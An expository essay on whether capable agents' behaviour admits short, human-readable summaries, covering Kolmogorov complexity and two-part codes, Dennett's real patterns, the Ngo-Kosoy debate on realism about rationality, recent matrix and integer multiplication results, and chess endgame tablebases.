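# Whether the behaviour of capable agents can be summarised in simple patterns that people can read

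## What would it mean to summarise an agent's behaviour?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response. People, chess programs, trading bots and even thermostats are agents. Some AI safety researchers expect very capable agents to behave in a few recurring ways that people could write down beforehand. Others expect agents to become harder to understand as they become more capable. If these patterns exist, people can plan for very capable agents before anyone builds one. Otherwise, the only way to find out what an agent will do may be to run it.

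An agent's *policy* is the full rule that fixes what it does in each situation it could meet. Its behaviour is the part of the policy that an observer sees. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) describes behaviour as one particular instance of the policy. Even a modest policy is enormous when written out as a table. An agent that checks twenty yes-or-no facts and then picks one of two actions can face 2^20 (1,048,576) situations, and the table needs an entry for each. A summary is meant to be short enough for people to read and still get most of the entries right.

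### Counting simplicity in bits

Occam's razor is the rule that, among explanations that fit the evidence, one should prefer the simpler. It is named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, who warned against positing more things than necessary. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Occam's Razor* (2016), doubts that Ockham meant any of the things people now mean by it. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of simple model, those with few meaningful parts and those with little freedom to fit different data. Quantum electrodynamics has many parts but very little freedom, so it is complicated in the first sense and simple in the second.

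Most of the arguments about agents rely on a measure called *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that prints a thing and then stops. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) illustrates it with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is the block 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence itself can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s in no particular order, and its description length falls between the other two, at roughly 7,200 bits.

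No program can find the shortest program for every input. Finding a short program for an input proves that its shortest description is at most that long, but failing to find one proves very little, since a shorter description may still exist.

A *simplicity prior* turns these lengths into probabilities. It gives each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with each extra bit of description length, so a hypothesis of L bits gets a weight of 2^−L. A hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* (2007) explains the factor of two with a coin that lands HTTHHT. The theory that the coin was rigged to produce exactly that sequence fits the data 64 times better than the theory of a fair coin, which gave the sequence one chance in 64. Without a penalty for the longer theory, every fair coin would look rigged in hindsight.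 But a program that stores the six outcomes needs six extra bits, and halving the probability for each bit makes the rigged theory 64 times less likely at the start, which exactly cancels its advantage.

None of this shows that the world is simple. Grünwald treats Occam's razor as a strategy for learning from small samples, so it can be clever or stupid but not true or false. Shalizi goes further and thinks experience flatly contradicts the hope that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

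### A rule plus its errors

Real behaviour is messy, so a rule that gets every choice right may well be as long as the record of the choices. *Two-part coding* deals with this by letting the rule be wrong and charging for the mistakes. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes the set-up as a message from Alice to Bob. Both already have the list of situations, and Bob needs to learn what happened in each. Alice first sends a hypothesis H, then sends the data D in a code that takes the hypothesis for granted. The cost of the message is

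L(H) + L(D|H),

the bits for the rule plus the bits for correcting it. The better the rule, the less there is to correct. The shortest message also picks out the most probable hypothesis under the simplicity prior, because 2 raised to minus that total is the prior weight of H multiplied by the probability that H gives to the data.

A *summary* of behaviour, then, is a description that, together with the list of its errors, is shorter than the record of the behaviour.

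Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a record of 1,000 two-way choices made by an agent. Sending the choices one by one takes 1,000 bits. If she has a 50-bit rule that predicts the choices correctly 90% of the time, she can send the rule and then mark where it was right or wrong. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, so each correct prediction takes about 0.152 bits to confirm and each error takes about 3.322 bits to flag. The 900 correct predictions and 100 errors together take about 469 bits. Adding the rule brings the message to 519 bits, ignoring the ten or so bits needed to tell Bob the error rate. The message counts as a summary because it is only a little over half the length of the original record.

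Using a 50-bit rule that is right 60% of the time makes Alice's message longer. Confirming each correct prediction takes 0.737 bits and flagging each error takes 1.322, for a total of 971 bits over the whole record. Including the rule brings the message to 1,021 bits, whereas Alice could send the choices alone in 1,000.

| Description | Bits for the rule | Bits for the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
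| The bare record | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rule right 90% of the time | 50 | 469 | 519 |
| Rule right 60% of the time | 50 | 971 | 1,021 |

This verdict is justified, even though 600 hits out of 1,000 is far more than luck would give a rule picked in advance. There are 2^50 possible rules of that length, about a quadrillion, and if all of them were tested against pure coin tosses, more than 100,000 should score 60% or better by accident. Finding such a rule after seeing the choices is therefore not evidence of a real pattern. Over 1,000 choices, a 50-bit rule has to be right about 63% of the time to shorten the record of those choices by as many bits as it takes to state the rule.

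The answer also depends on how many choices we observe. The weak rule saves about 0.03 bits per choice, so if that rate holds, the savings exceed the bits needed to state the rule after some 1,700 choices. Over 10,000 choices, the rule shortens the message to about 9,760 bits, which makes it a summary, though a modest one.

Measuring message length also exposes statements that only sound like explanations. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who explains the sequence 0101010101 by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. Witchcraft is compatible with any sequence, so the sender still has to spell out all ten digits, and the accusation only makes the message longer. "The agent did what it wanted" has the same defect until someone states what the agent wants specifically enough to rule out some actions.

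But the definition is too broad in one respect. Suppose an agent runs on a program of a million bits and uses no randomness. Once the record passes a million choices, the program itself is an error-free description that is shorter than the record. So any such agent eventually has a summary, but it is useless to a person, who could only apply it by running the agent. People want a *human-legible* summary, one that a person can state and use to predict the agent without running it.

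### Dennett's real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Real Patterns* (1991), used the same method to ask whether beliefs and desires exist. He started with a simpler case, six printed frames of 900 dots each. The same program printed every frame as ten rows of dots, alternating ten black and ten white, but added more random noise to some frames than to others. Sending any frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. For a frame with little noise, sending "ten black, ten white, repeat" and a list of the dots that break the rule takes far fewer bits. The list grows with the noise, and for the noisiest frame the rule and its exceptions take slightly more bits than the dots themselves.

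Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full record, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". People can easily see the bars in a fairly noisy frame of dots, but the same dots rewritten as hexadecimal digits look random, and nobody would find the pattern even though it is still there.

Suppose two people, Jones and Brown, bet on the next dot. Jones uses a crude pattern and expects a high error rate. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown thinks Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that Brown has to work much harder for each prediction, and that Jones is getting just as rich. Dennett does not think there has to be a fact about who is right, and bit counts can support this view. In the example of the 1,000 choices, the 50-bit rule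 with 10% errors came to 519 bits, and a 230-bit rule with 5% errors comes to 516. The totals are nearly equal, and a person would surely rather use the 50-bit rule.

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who each interpret a woman named Ella's actions in terms of her beliefs, wants and intentions. Both have predicted her behaviour well for years. Brown now predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did when Ella ordered the lobster instead of the steak. Two summaries can be equally good overall and still disagree about the case that matters most, because a count of bits doesn't measure how serious an error is. This is a concern for anyone who wants to use a summary of an agent to foresee rare and dangerous acts.

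Whether compression is the right test of what is real remains in dispute. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work undermines the usual case for it. We can still use compression to test whether somebody has summarised something without settling that dispute.

### Short in which language?

A program has to be in some language, and the same thing can be short in one and long in another. The standard reply is the *invariance theorem*. For any two general-purpose languages A and U there is a constant c such that, for every sequence x,

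K_U(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c,

where K is the length of the shortest program in the language named. The proof is easy to picture. Take the shortest program in A, put in front of it an interpreter for A written in U, and the result is a program in U. The constant is the length of the interpreter, and it stays the same however long x gets. So for very long sequences the choice of language washes out.

The choice of language can still matter for short strings. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable languages would agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". That difference is small for a text as long as *War and Peace*, which was Kolmogorov's example, but the 90% rule above saved only 481 bits, so a change of language could wipe out the saving.

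The dependence of simplicity on language is a bigger problem if one may choose the language after seeing the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that for a given sequence, two machines chosen afterwards can differ by any amount in the assessments they give. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives an example. In an ordinary language, a string of all zeros is simpler than a string of some zeros followed by ones. In a "gruesome" language with odd enough primitive operations, the order reverses, and someone who has seen ten zeros and follows Occam's razor may expect a one. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, describes the extreme case, in which the vocabulary has a single term for every possible fact and all behaviours are equally simple.

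A description can be made to look short by choosing a language that suits it, and the obvious defence is to fix the language first. Dennett considers a cheat who names the six frames A to F and sends one letter to transmit each. But in a system that can name any frame of 900 dots, the longest names are 900 bits long. Someone still has to choose which language to fix, and if the summary is for people, it has to be a language they know.

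An explanation that is short in human language can be very long as a computer program. Yudkowsky compares two explanations of lightning. The Norse one is that a powerful agent, Thor, got angry and threw a bolt. The other is Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. The Thor explanation takes one sentence, while Maxwell's equations take years of schooling because the listener needs calculus first. But a programmer can simulate Maxwell's equations with a fairly small program, and a simulation of an angry mind would be vastly longer. "Angry" is a short description only because the listener's brain already has the machinery for anger, so the speaker doesn't have to explain how it works.

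In terms of the theorem, the constant between a programming language and a human being's language is the length of an interpreter for human concepts. Nobody has measured it, but it presumably includes a good part of a human mind, which would make it far longer than Kolmogorov's hundreds of bits. A policy with a tiny program may therefore have no description that a person can use. But the interpreter also lets people describe some complicated behaviour briefly. Dennett remarks that it is easy to predict that somebody will duck when a brick comes flying, and hopeless to trace the photons and neurotransmitters involved. "She saw it coming" can be so short because the speaker and the listener both already have the interpreter. It is much less clear how well such descriptions work for an agent whose mind is unlike a human one.

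### Four claims that run together

With these distinctions in hand, the idea that capable agents are "simple" comes apart into four claims:

1. Intelligence has a simple theory.
2. A capable agent has a short program.
3. A capable agent has a simple goal.
4. A capable agent's behaviour has a human-legible summary.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo named the claim about theory "realism about rationality" and disputed it with another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy. People often move from this claim down the list to the claim about behaviour, which would be useful in practice, but none of the steps is obviously valid.

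A simple theory of intelligence wouldn't necessarily let us describe intelligent things briefly. Natural selection can be explained on a page, but it produces genomes that take far more space to write down. Perhaps how learning works can also be explained briefly, even though learners themselves are full of detail.

A short program doesn't imply a simple goal either. An agent that copies whatever its opponent did last has about as short a program as an agent can have, and it isn't obvious that it wants anything. One can say that it wants to copy, but that only restates the program. A short program may also produce behaviour that people can't read. Dennett points out that the "random" number generator in an ordinary computer is a short subroutine whose output looks patternless to anyone who lacks the code. Even someone who has the code may be unable to work out the output if the computation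 takes too long to follow (the technical term for this running time is logical depth).

Knowing an agent's simple goal does not always let an observer predict its behaviour. Chakraborti and colleagues picture an agent crossing a grid towards a goal that the observer knows. Several routes are equally sensible, so the observer will understand whichever one the agent takes, but could not have predicted it. (In their field, "legible" has a narrower meaning, that the behaviour reveals the goal.) The same problem arises in chess. Dennett estimates that assuming one's opponent is trying to win usually eliminates only ninety per cent of the legal moves, which would leave three out of thirty. That saves a respectable number of bits, but the observer still can't tell which piece will move next.

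The claim about behaviour could also be true without the other three. A commuter's neighbours can predict which train she will take tomorrow, even though her brain is extremely complicated, there is no agreed theory of how it works, and she may want many things that conflict.

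## Does Occam's razor imply that intelligence has a simple theory?

Ngo set out the dispute in a 2018 essay that compares intelligence with two other useful concepts, momentum and evolutionary fitness. Physicists have an exact equation for momentum and can prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write a simple equation for an animal's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thinks they never will, because fitness depends on the whole organism, its genes and its surroundings. For example, a thick coat helps a fox in the Arctic but would probably kill it in the Sahara.

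In these terms, realism about rationality is the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like fitness. People who hold it tend to expect a simple and powerful theory of intelligence and a single ideal way of making decisions. They also tend to see contradictory preferences as a serious defect in a mind, even when they do no harm. Ngo doubts these claims, though he doesn't say they are all false, because the intelligent things we can inspect, such as brains and neural networks, are messy. He admits that people cope with many problems that their ancestors never evolved to solve, which suggests that human intelligence contains something general. But an animal can also thrive in a habitat that is new to its species, and this doesn't mean that an equation can describe fitness.

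Ngo later decided that the essay had conflated two questions. The first is how lawlike the best description of how intelligence works will be. Electricity is very lawlike, and people could relate voltage, current and resistance before they knew about electrons. The second is whether intelligence has a well-defined limit, a "perfect rationality" that minds approach as they improve. Ngo now uses "realism about rationality" only for the belief in such a limit.

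A concept can be useful without having a limit of this kind. Einstein learned a lot by thinking about what happens at extreme speeds. Ngo doubts that anyone could have discovered evolution in the same way, by imagining organisms that live for ever or have endless children. Even now that we have the theory of evolution, he doesn't think "perfect fitness" means anything. If "perfect rationality" is also meaningless, studying it won't help people foresee what real AI systems will do. By 2020, Ngo saw this as the core of the disagreement.

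### Kosoy's argument

Kosoy thinks that Occam's razor gives us a reason to expect a simple theory. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. We should expect fundamental things to have simple theories.
2. Complicated detail enters when we zoom in on particular things.
3. Rationality is more fundamental than physics.
4. So we should expect rationality to have a simple theory.

Kosoy's example of zooming in is the coastline of Africa. No short equation describes it, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all those that have ever existed on any planet. The physics of planets, which determines what shapes continents can have, should be much simpler.

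This part of the argument is sound, because a whole collection can be far simpler than a typical member of it, in the sense of having a shorter description. A program of a few lines can print every possible sequence of a million bits. But for nearly all of those sequences, a program that prints only that one must be about a million bits long, since it has to specify which sequence to print.

The premise about fundamental things is weaker than it looks. Occam's razor ranks the theories that fit the evidence, but it doesn't limit how long the best one will be. Kosoy herself insists that the razor applies to our maps of the world, not to the world itself, and a preference for short maps can't guarantee that a short map of intelligence will be good. The best evidence for the premise is that researchers have found compact laws in fundamental physics, but that subject is very unlike the study of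 minds.

A simple theory of intelligence may be true but not very useful. Ngo doesn't count AIXI, a formula for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, as a simple and powerful theory of intelligence. He compares it to physics, which applies to every living thing but isn't a simple and powerful description of biology.

Kosoy also argued that rationality is more fundamental than physics, because people need the rules of rationality to form correct beliefs about anything, including physics. Ngo disagreed, replying that mathematics lets us analyse tic-tac-toe but is much more complex than the game. He suspected that this wouldn't satisfy her, and she could answer that a player needs only a tiny part of mathematics to solve tic-tac-toe. Still, the example shows that we can't infer that a tool is simple just because we need it to understand something simple.

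Another participant pointed out that "fundamental" has two meanings here. Rationality is fundamental to knowing, because nobody can arrive at physics without reasoning, while physics is fundamental in nature, because everyone who reasons is made of matter. The compact laws found so far describe things that are fundamental in nature, and it isn't clear why things that are fundamental to knowing should have compact laws too. Biologists needed microscopes to learn about bacteria, but it doesn't follow that microscopes are simpler than bacteria. Kosoy could fairly reply that a microscope is one particular instrument, like a brain, whereas she means the rules that any good reasoner follows. But she would then need a separate reason to think that those rules are few and short.

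Her argument also assumes that rationality is a single thing. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a division among AI researchers on this point. Realists believe that one universal process makes up intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists reject all three claims. The two groups would disagree, for instance, about desert ants, which find their way home by keeping track of how far they have gone and in which direction. This method suits a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a path, by different means, while a pluralist would say that "planning a path" is a category that human observers impose on two quite different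 activities.

Realists can point out that physics has universal laws even though the world is full of variety. Pluralists reply, according to Oldenburg and colleagues, that this comparison assumes the point in dispute, that intelligence has universal building blocks. The reply also works against Kosoy, who can't show that rationality is more fundamental than physics without first showing that rationality is a single thing. But she doesn't need everything these realists believe, because a theory of which minds are possible could be simple without ranking a dolphin's intelligence against a person's.

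Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected to the way Ngo framed the debate. In his review of the essay, he agreed that rationality is probably closer to fitness than to momentum, but he didn't think this mattered much. The theory of evolution is useful to biologists even though it relies on the untidy concept of fitness, and Demski wants a similar theory for agents. One of his critics answered that imprecise theories only help with problems they apply to directly, as when evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. Engineers can build a search engine on top of logic gates only because the theory of logic gates is almost exactly right, so errors don't accumulate across layers. The critic doubted that any theory of rationality would be precise enough to build on.

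Kosoy disagreed that fitness is so untidy, since it is the expected number of an organism's descendants and biologists use mathematical models of it. Ngo answered that intelligence can be defined just as briefly, as expected performance on a broad range of tasks, but that this only provides a way to measure it, and he wanted an account of how it works. His answer seems right, because a short definition of success doesn't identify the traits that lead to it.

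### What a theory of all minds would leave out

If Kosoy is right, the simple theory she expects would describe the space of possible minds. She says each particular mind can still be complicated, because it has to suit its hardware, goals and environment, and will also have arbitrary flaws. She pictures knowledge of intelligence as a tower with the abstract theory at the bottom. The next floor deals with a particular model of computation and is already messier, and each further detail about the hardware or environment adds another floor.

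Her theory would therefore be related to any one mind roughly as the few-line program is to one of the million-bit sequences. It could be very short and still leave out almost everything that distinguishes one agent from another, including most of what an observer would need to predict a particular agent's behaviour.

Demski made a similar distinction. He believes that people may one day understand rationality precisely enough to build an agent from the ground up. He thinks that predicting the agent's general behaviour before anyone builds or runs it is a very different problem, which will require much more approximate models. Kosoy doesn't expect exact predictions either, because she thinks that predicting an agent accurately amounts to running it.

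She hopes for a theory that sorts agents into kinds and shows what guarantees are possible for each. She compares it to complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. An engineer who learns that a problem takes exponential time knows not to promise quick answers for large inputs, even without knowing the best program for it. Cryptography is her most encouraging example. It had little useful theory in the 1960s, but cryptographers can now trace the security of many different protocols back to a few well-studied conjectures.

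### The matrix multiplication dispute

One participant had agreed with Kosoy but changed his or her mind after reading Ngo's essay. The participant objected that algorithms do not get simpler as they get better. For example, neural networks recognise handwriting better than any program that people write by hand, but they are far harder to understand. Similarly, each faster method of matrix multiplication seemed to be more complicated than the one before.

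A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes n³ multiplications, because the answer has n² entries and each takes n multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to split each matrix into four blocks and combine them with seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight, but more additions. The same method can be repeated inside each block until only single numbers are left. For matrices with 1,024 rows, this reduces the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. In general, the number grows as n^2.807 instead of n³.

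The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices can approach. Nobody knew its value in 2018. It had to be at least 2, since any method must produce all n² entries of the answer, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

Kosoy answered the objection by describing two ways in which the story could end, and she thought that one of them was likely to be true:

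- There is a best exponent. The algorithm that reaches it (or comes as close as we like) is simple enough for human mathematicians to find and understand, and so is a proof that nothing does better.
- Better exponents require longer and longer programs, without end, and finding a program for a given exponent is intractable or even impossible. In that case, human mathematicians can find and understand a proof of this fact.

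In both cases people would understand how hard matrix multiplication is, and she expects them to understand intelligence in the same sense. But if intelligence is like the second case, capable programs are very hard to find, and she would expect human-level AI to take much longer.

For a long time the objection looked strong. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached 2.376 in 1990. Over the next 36 years, researchers put great effort into refining the same general approach but lowered the figure by only about 0.005. The last of these reductions, to 2.371177, came from an AI-based optimiser at Google DeepMind in August 2026.

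The upper bound on the exponent then fell quickly, as Zhou (2026) recounts in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*. For matrices of complex numbers, OpenAI proved a bound of 2.258 in September and 9/4 (2.25) in October. Others soon extended the October result to every *field*, meaning every number system with the usual addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

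OpenAI's October argument showed that fast algorithms exist without constructing them. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave a self-contained proof that does construct them, and its main trick uses little more than school algebra. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on. Instead of multiplying A by each of them separately, we multiply it by the c differences

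Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁,

where z is the variable in the polynomials. If we shift each result by the right power of z and add them all up, everything in the middle cancels and leaves

AP₁ − z^c APc₊₁.

When c is large enough, these two products occupy separate stretches of the sum, so we can read off AP₁ directly. The differences then give us AP₂, AP₃ and the rest, one at a time, so we get c + 1 products from c multiplications. Pass generalises a construction of OpenAI's and uses the empty stretch between the two products in the sum to carry part of one more product, which gives c + 2 outputs from c multiplications.

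Each encoded polynomial is slightly longer than the original, which eats up some of the saving. But repeating the trick in many variables multiplies what remains. Further steps turn the result into a rule for multiplying block matrices, which we can apply over and over as Strassen did. For a given c, the method achieves any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, which already beats the August record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, with c = 1,000 it is 2.251, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

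Nobody will ever use these algorithms, which Pass calls "galactic" because the constants hidden in the formula are enormous. The block rule for a large c would also be enormous if written out in full, but its description length stays small because one procedure generates the whole family, and getting closer to 9/4 only means changing a few numbers in it. In Kosoy's second ending, by contrast, every improvement requires a longer program, and finding it is hopeless.

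Other people also put the faster method in a form they could explain. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) reduced it to five ingredients and four rules for combining them, and proved that no combination of those ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. Shpilka (2026) published a further exposition, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, as did Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. All of this happened less than six weeks after the date on OpenAI's preprint.

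The proof that 9/4 is optimal is much harder to follow. It is 111 pages long and depends on companion papers released on the same day, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The result is easy to state. Any arithmetic circuit (a fixed network of arithmetic operations) that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. OpenAI also formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

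If some algorithm beat 9/4, one could use it to shrink a certain kind of network again and again. These networks test whether all the words in a list are different, and a separate theorem limits how small they can get. Repeated shrinking would take them below that limit, so no such algorithm can exist.

The proof centres on a simple picture, which places the two matrices and their product at the tips of a tripod with arms of length one. Each pair shares one index, shown as the path between their two tips. Any two tips are 2 apart, so the three distances add up to 6. Zhou explains that the "price" of one bit shared by all three tips is 8/3, and 6 divided by 8/3 is 9/4. Most of the 111 pages go into getting from this picture to the shrinking networks.

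Kosoy's first ending has largely come true. A readable family of algorithms approaches the best possible exponent, and there is a proof that no algorithm beats it. But she expected human mathematicians to be able to find these results, and an AI system found both the algorithm and the proof first. Human mathematicians now understand the algorithm. They have had the optimality proof for less than two weeks, so it is too early to know whether it has an elementary version. Zhou has already used the geometry behind the proof to prove new theorems, which is a good sign.

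The objector was also partly right. The school method is still far simpler than anything that beats it, so going from 3 to 9/4 meant giving up a lot of simplicity. But not every improvement added complexity. The largest drop in decades came from a new idea that people could soon explain from scratch.

### Pretty and ugly constants

Some people guessed from its appearance alone that 2.371177 wasn't the final answer. In Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch calls constants "pretty" or "ugly" and says that only a pretty one is a plausible final answer. He thought 2.371177 was too ugly. When OpenAI reached 2.25, he found it pretty enough and decided to believe it was the final answer if nobody improved on it within 23 days. A month later, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*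 (2026), he admitted that it had never occurred to him that anyone would *prove* 2.25 optimal.

Gasarch's test applies Occam's razor to numbers, since a pretty constant is roughly one with a short description. The test did well on 2.25, but 2 is even prettier, and the many researchers who expected the exponent to be 2 were wrong.

The test did worse on the multiplication of whole numbers. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that one can multiply two n-bit numbers in about n log n steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found an algorithm that does so in 2019, and most experts believed that nothing could be faster. In October 2026 OpenAI released a faster one. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, gives its running time as about

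n(log n)^(1 − ε), with ε = 2^−182.

So the pretty answer was wrong, and an extremely ugly one replaced it. Computational Complexity reports that open-source contributors checked the algorithm in Lean and raised ε to 2^−14.38, or about one part in 21,000, which is still ugly.

Harvey thinks this improvement is enormous, although it looks small. The previous improvements, from 1971 onwards, removed factors that grow even more slowly than the logarithm of a logarithm, and any fixed positive power of log n, however small, eventually outgrows all of them. He is surprised that ε can be above zero at all, so its exact value hardly matters to him.

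The new algorithm also fits the objection that better means more complicated. It builds directly on the one by Harvey and van der Hoeven, which Harvey suspects very few people fully understand. Harvey, who is one of those few, worked very hard on the new paper for two weeks with an AI model explaining it to him, and understood only a small part of it.

The value of ε rose from 2^−182 to 2^−14.38 in less than three weeks, and somebody may yet find a pretty exponent with a readable algorithm. The matrix exponent looked ugly for 36 years before someone did so. Whole-number multiplication could also be a case of Kosoy's second ending, an endless sequence of increasingly complicated algorithms.

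### How much the example can carry

Matrix multiplication was a fair test in one respect, because the objector chose it in 2018, before anyone knew how it would turn out. It shows that a long run of increasingly complicated improvements can end in a clean answer, but not that this usually happens, and whole-number multiplication currently points the other way. Anyone who took the old record as strong evidence that intelligence has no simple core should be less confident now, but two examples can't establish a general rule either way.

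Ngo mainly doubts whether intelligence has a well-defined limit at all. Finding the exponent of matrix multiplication can't settle this, and neither can similar examples, because nobody ever doubted that matrix multiplication has such a limit. It is an exactly defined task, and the exponent measures success with a single number.

Even this clean answer depends on the kind of machine. The lower bound holds for circuits that do arithmetic on whole entries at a time. Computational Complexity notes that nobody has proved it for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits, so the exponent might still be 2 there. Kosoy's tower would suggest something like this, since in her picture the theory gets messier as soon as one specifies the machine.

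The result is still a good model of what a simple theory of intelligence might offer, because it is one short statement about every arithmetic circuit that multiplies matrices, including circuits too complicated for anyone to read. Similar theorems about agents would let people prove limits on what an agent can do without understanding how it works, but wouldn't let them predict what it will do. Someone who knows that a circuit needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications still can't tell from that which two numbers it will multiply next.

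## If a simple rule produces the behaviour, can people read the behaviour?

Chess endings are a good place to test this, because computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. The results are stored in *endgame tablebases*, files that give the outcome of each position under perfect play and usually the number of moves needed to reach it. A program that looks up its moves in these files never makes a mistake. Its goal is simple, and so is the program that generates the files.

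### Working backwards from checkmate

Programmers generate a tablebase by *backward induction*, which means starting from the end of the game and working towards earlier positions. The computer goes through these steps:

1. List every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark as lost every position in which the player to move is in checkmate.
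3. Mark as won every position from which the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. Mark as lost every position in which all the player's moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they add no new marks. Every position still unmarked is a draw.

Suppose White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7 against a lone king on c8. If White's king moves to c6, Black can only move to b8 or d8, and the queen mates on b7 or d7. The computer finds this by working backwards. It marks the two checkmates, then the two positions from which White can deliver them, then the position in which both of Black's moves lead to those two. It then records the position with White's king on c5 as a win in two moves.

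Captures and promotions (when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece) change which pieces are on the board, so the order in which the tables are built matters. Lichess' *Op1* explains that a full set of eight-piece tables would have to start with the endings that have no pawns, then add one pawn at a time. To solve rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, a computer needs 175 eight-piece endings. If it assumes that every pawn becomes a queen, it needs only 8, but it gets some positions wrong because occasionally a pawn must become a weaker piece instead.

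These steps include no strategy. They need only the rules of chess and a loop, which fit in a few pages of code, but the output is vast.

| Pieces | Legal positions | Longest win (moves) | Size of the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 115 | 1 GB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 243 | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 517 | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | 584 (endings without pawns) | about 2,000 TB (estimate) |

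*Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (Stiller, 1996) reported the record for the longest forced win with six pieces. In the seven-piece record, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture, according to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) describes the eight-piece record, which the physicist Marc Bourzutschky found. It was shorter than the 1,000-plus moves many people had guessed after the earlier jumps in length. Nobody has a full set of eight-piece tables yet. The part that Lichess offers covers 1.3% of the legal positions and takes up 63 tebibytes.

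The records in the table count moves until *conversion*, meaning checkmate or a capture or promotion that leaves a won position. Counting to checkmate gives 262 moves for six pieces and 549 for seven. Bourzutschky prefers to count to conversion because a few easy moves at the start can lengthen a count to checkmate. In the 549-move win, the hard part begins only after White promotes a pawn to a knight, which happens after six moves.

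The seven-piece tables take about 147 trillion bits, even after compression. If the program that generates them takes 100,000 bits, the tables are more than a billion times as long.

The measure a program minimises also affects which moves it chooses. In one simple position with a queen against a rook, a program that minimises the moves to checkmate mates on its second move. A program that minimises the moves to conversion takes the rook first and mates on its third. Both play perfectly by their own measure and always win from a won position.

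### What grandmasters made of the moves

The 262-move win comes from the ending of king, rook and knight against king and two knights. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* takes its title from the number of positions in that ending with White to move. Apart from its mirror images, no other position in the ending takes as long to win. If Black's king stood one square to the side, on a1 instead of b1, White would need only 121 moves. If the king stood on a2, b2 or c1, the game would be a draw. According to ChessBase, probably nobody will ever understand the point of the winning moves.

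The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through wins of this kind and compared the experience to having the meaning of life revealed to him in Estonian. He thought a grandmaster would understand such wins no better than somebody who had learned chess the day before.

The AI researcher Donald Michie wanted to find out how much people could learn if they tried, and he began with the ending of two bishops against a knight. Experts had believed since 1851 that the defender could draw by setting up a particular fortress, but the tables showed that the bishops win anyway. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) report that John Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied this ending and then took a test. He mastered only part of it.

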